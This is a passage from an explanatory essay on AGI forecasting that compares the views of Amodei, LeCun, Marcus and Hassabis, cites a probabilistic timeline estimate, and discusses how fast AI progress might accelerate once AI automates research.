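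The best-known researchers rely on different kinds of evidence to judge whether present methods are enough. Dario Amodei of Anthropic relies on trends and on a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help build their successors. In January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in many fields within one to two years. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, bases his argument on how the systems are designed. He thinks that a system trained to predict text lacks a model of the world, grounding in the senses, and the ability to plan. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, points to the errors that models keep making and doubts that deep learning can eliminate them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI around 2030, but thinks it may require another breakthrough or two because present models are inconsistent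 and don't learn continually.

Amodei's evidence is the easiest to measure, but much of it comes from his own company. If LeCun's argument is right, it would apply to larger models too, but parts of it have become harder to defend since GPT-6 Astra did so well at planning in unfamiliar games. Marcus points to real failures, though a list of current failures goes out of date quickly.

Some forecasters try to include all of this in one estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. AGI could arrive sooner through recursive self-improvement, or later if computing power runs short around 2028 or lasting memory isn't solved. The remaining 25%, for dates after 2045, is partly an allowance for being fundamentally wrong about everything, which few survey respondents would think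 to include.

For a mature mind, the most important of the three issues is how fast AI's abilities grow after they reach human level. Sarma and colleagues describe one camp that expects AI to compress years of progress into months or weeks, and another that expects steady improvement over several years. A third thinks a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates research from superintelligence, because hardware, data or the need for new theoretical ideas would slow progress. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters should reconsider their views if AI automates more than half of AI research. By Anthropic's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research in August 2026. If that share passes half and progress doesn't speed up, the third camp's view will be better supported.
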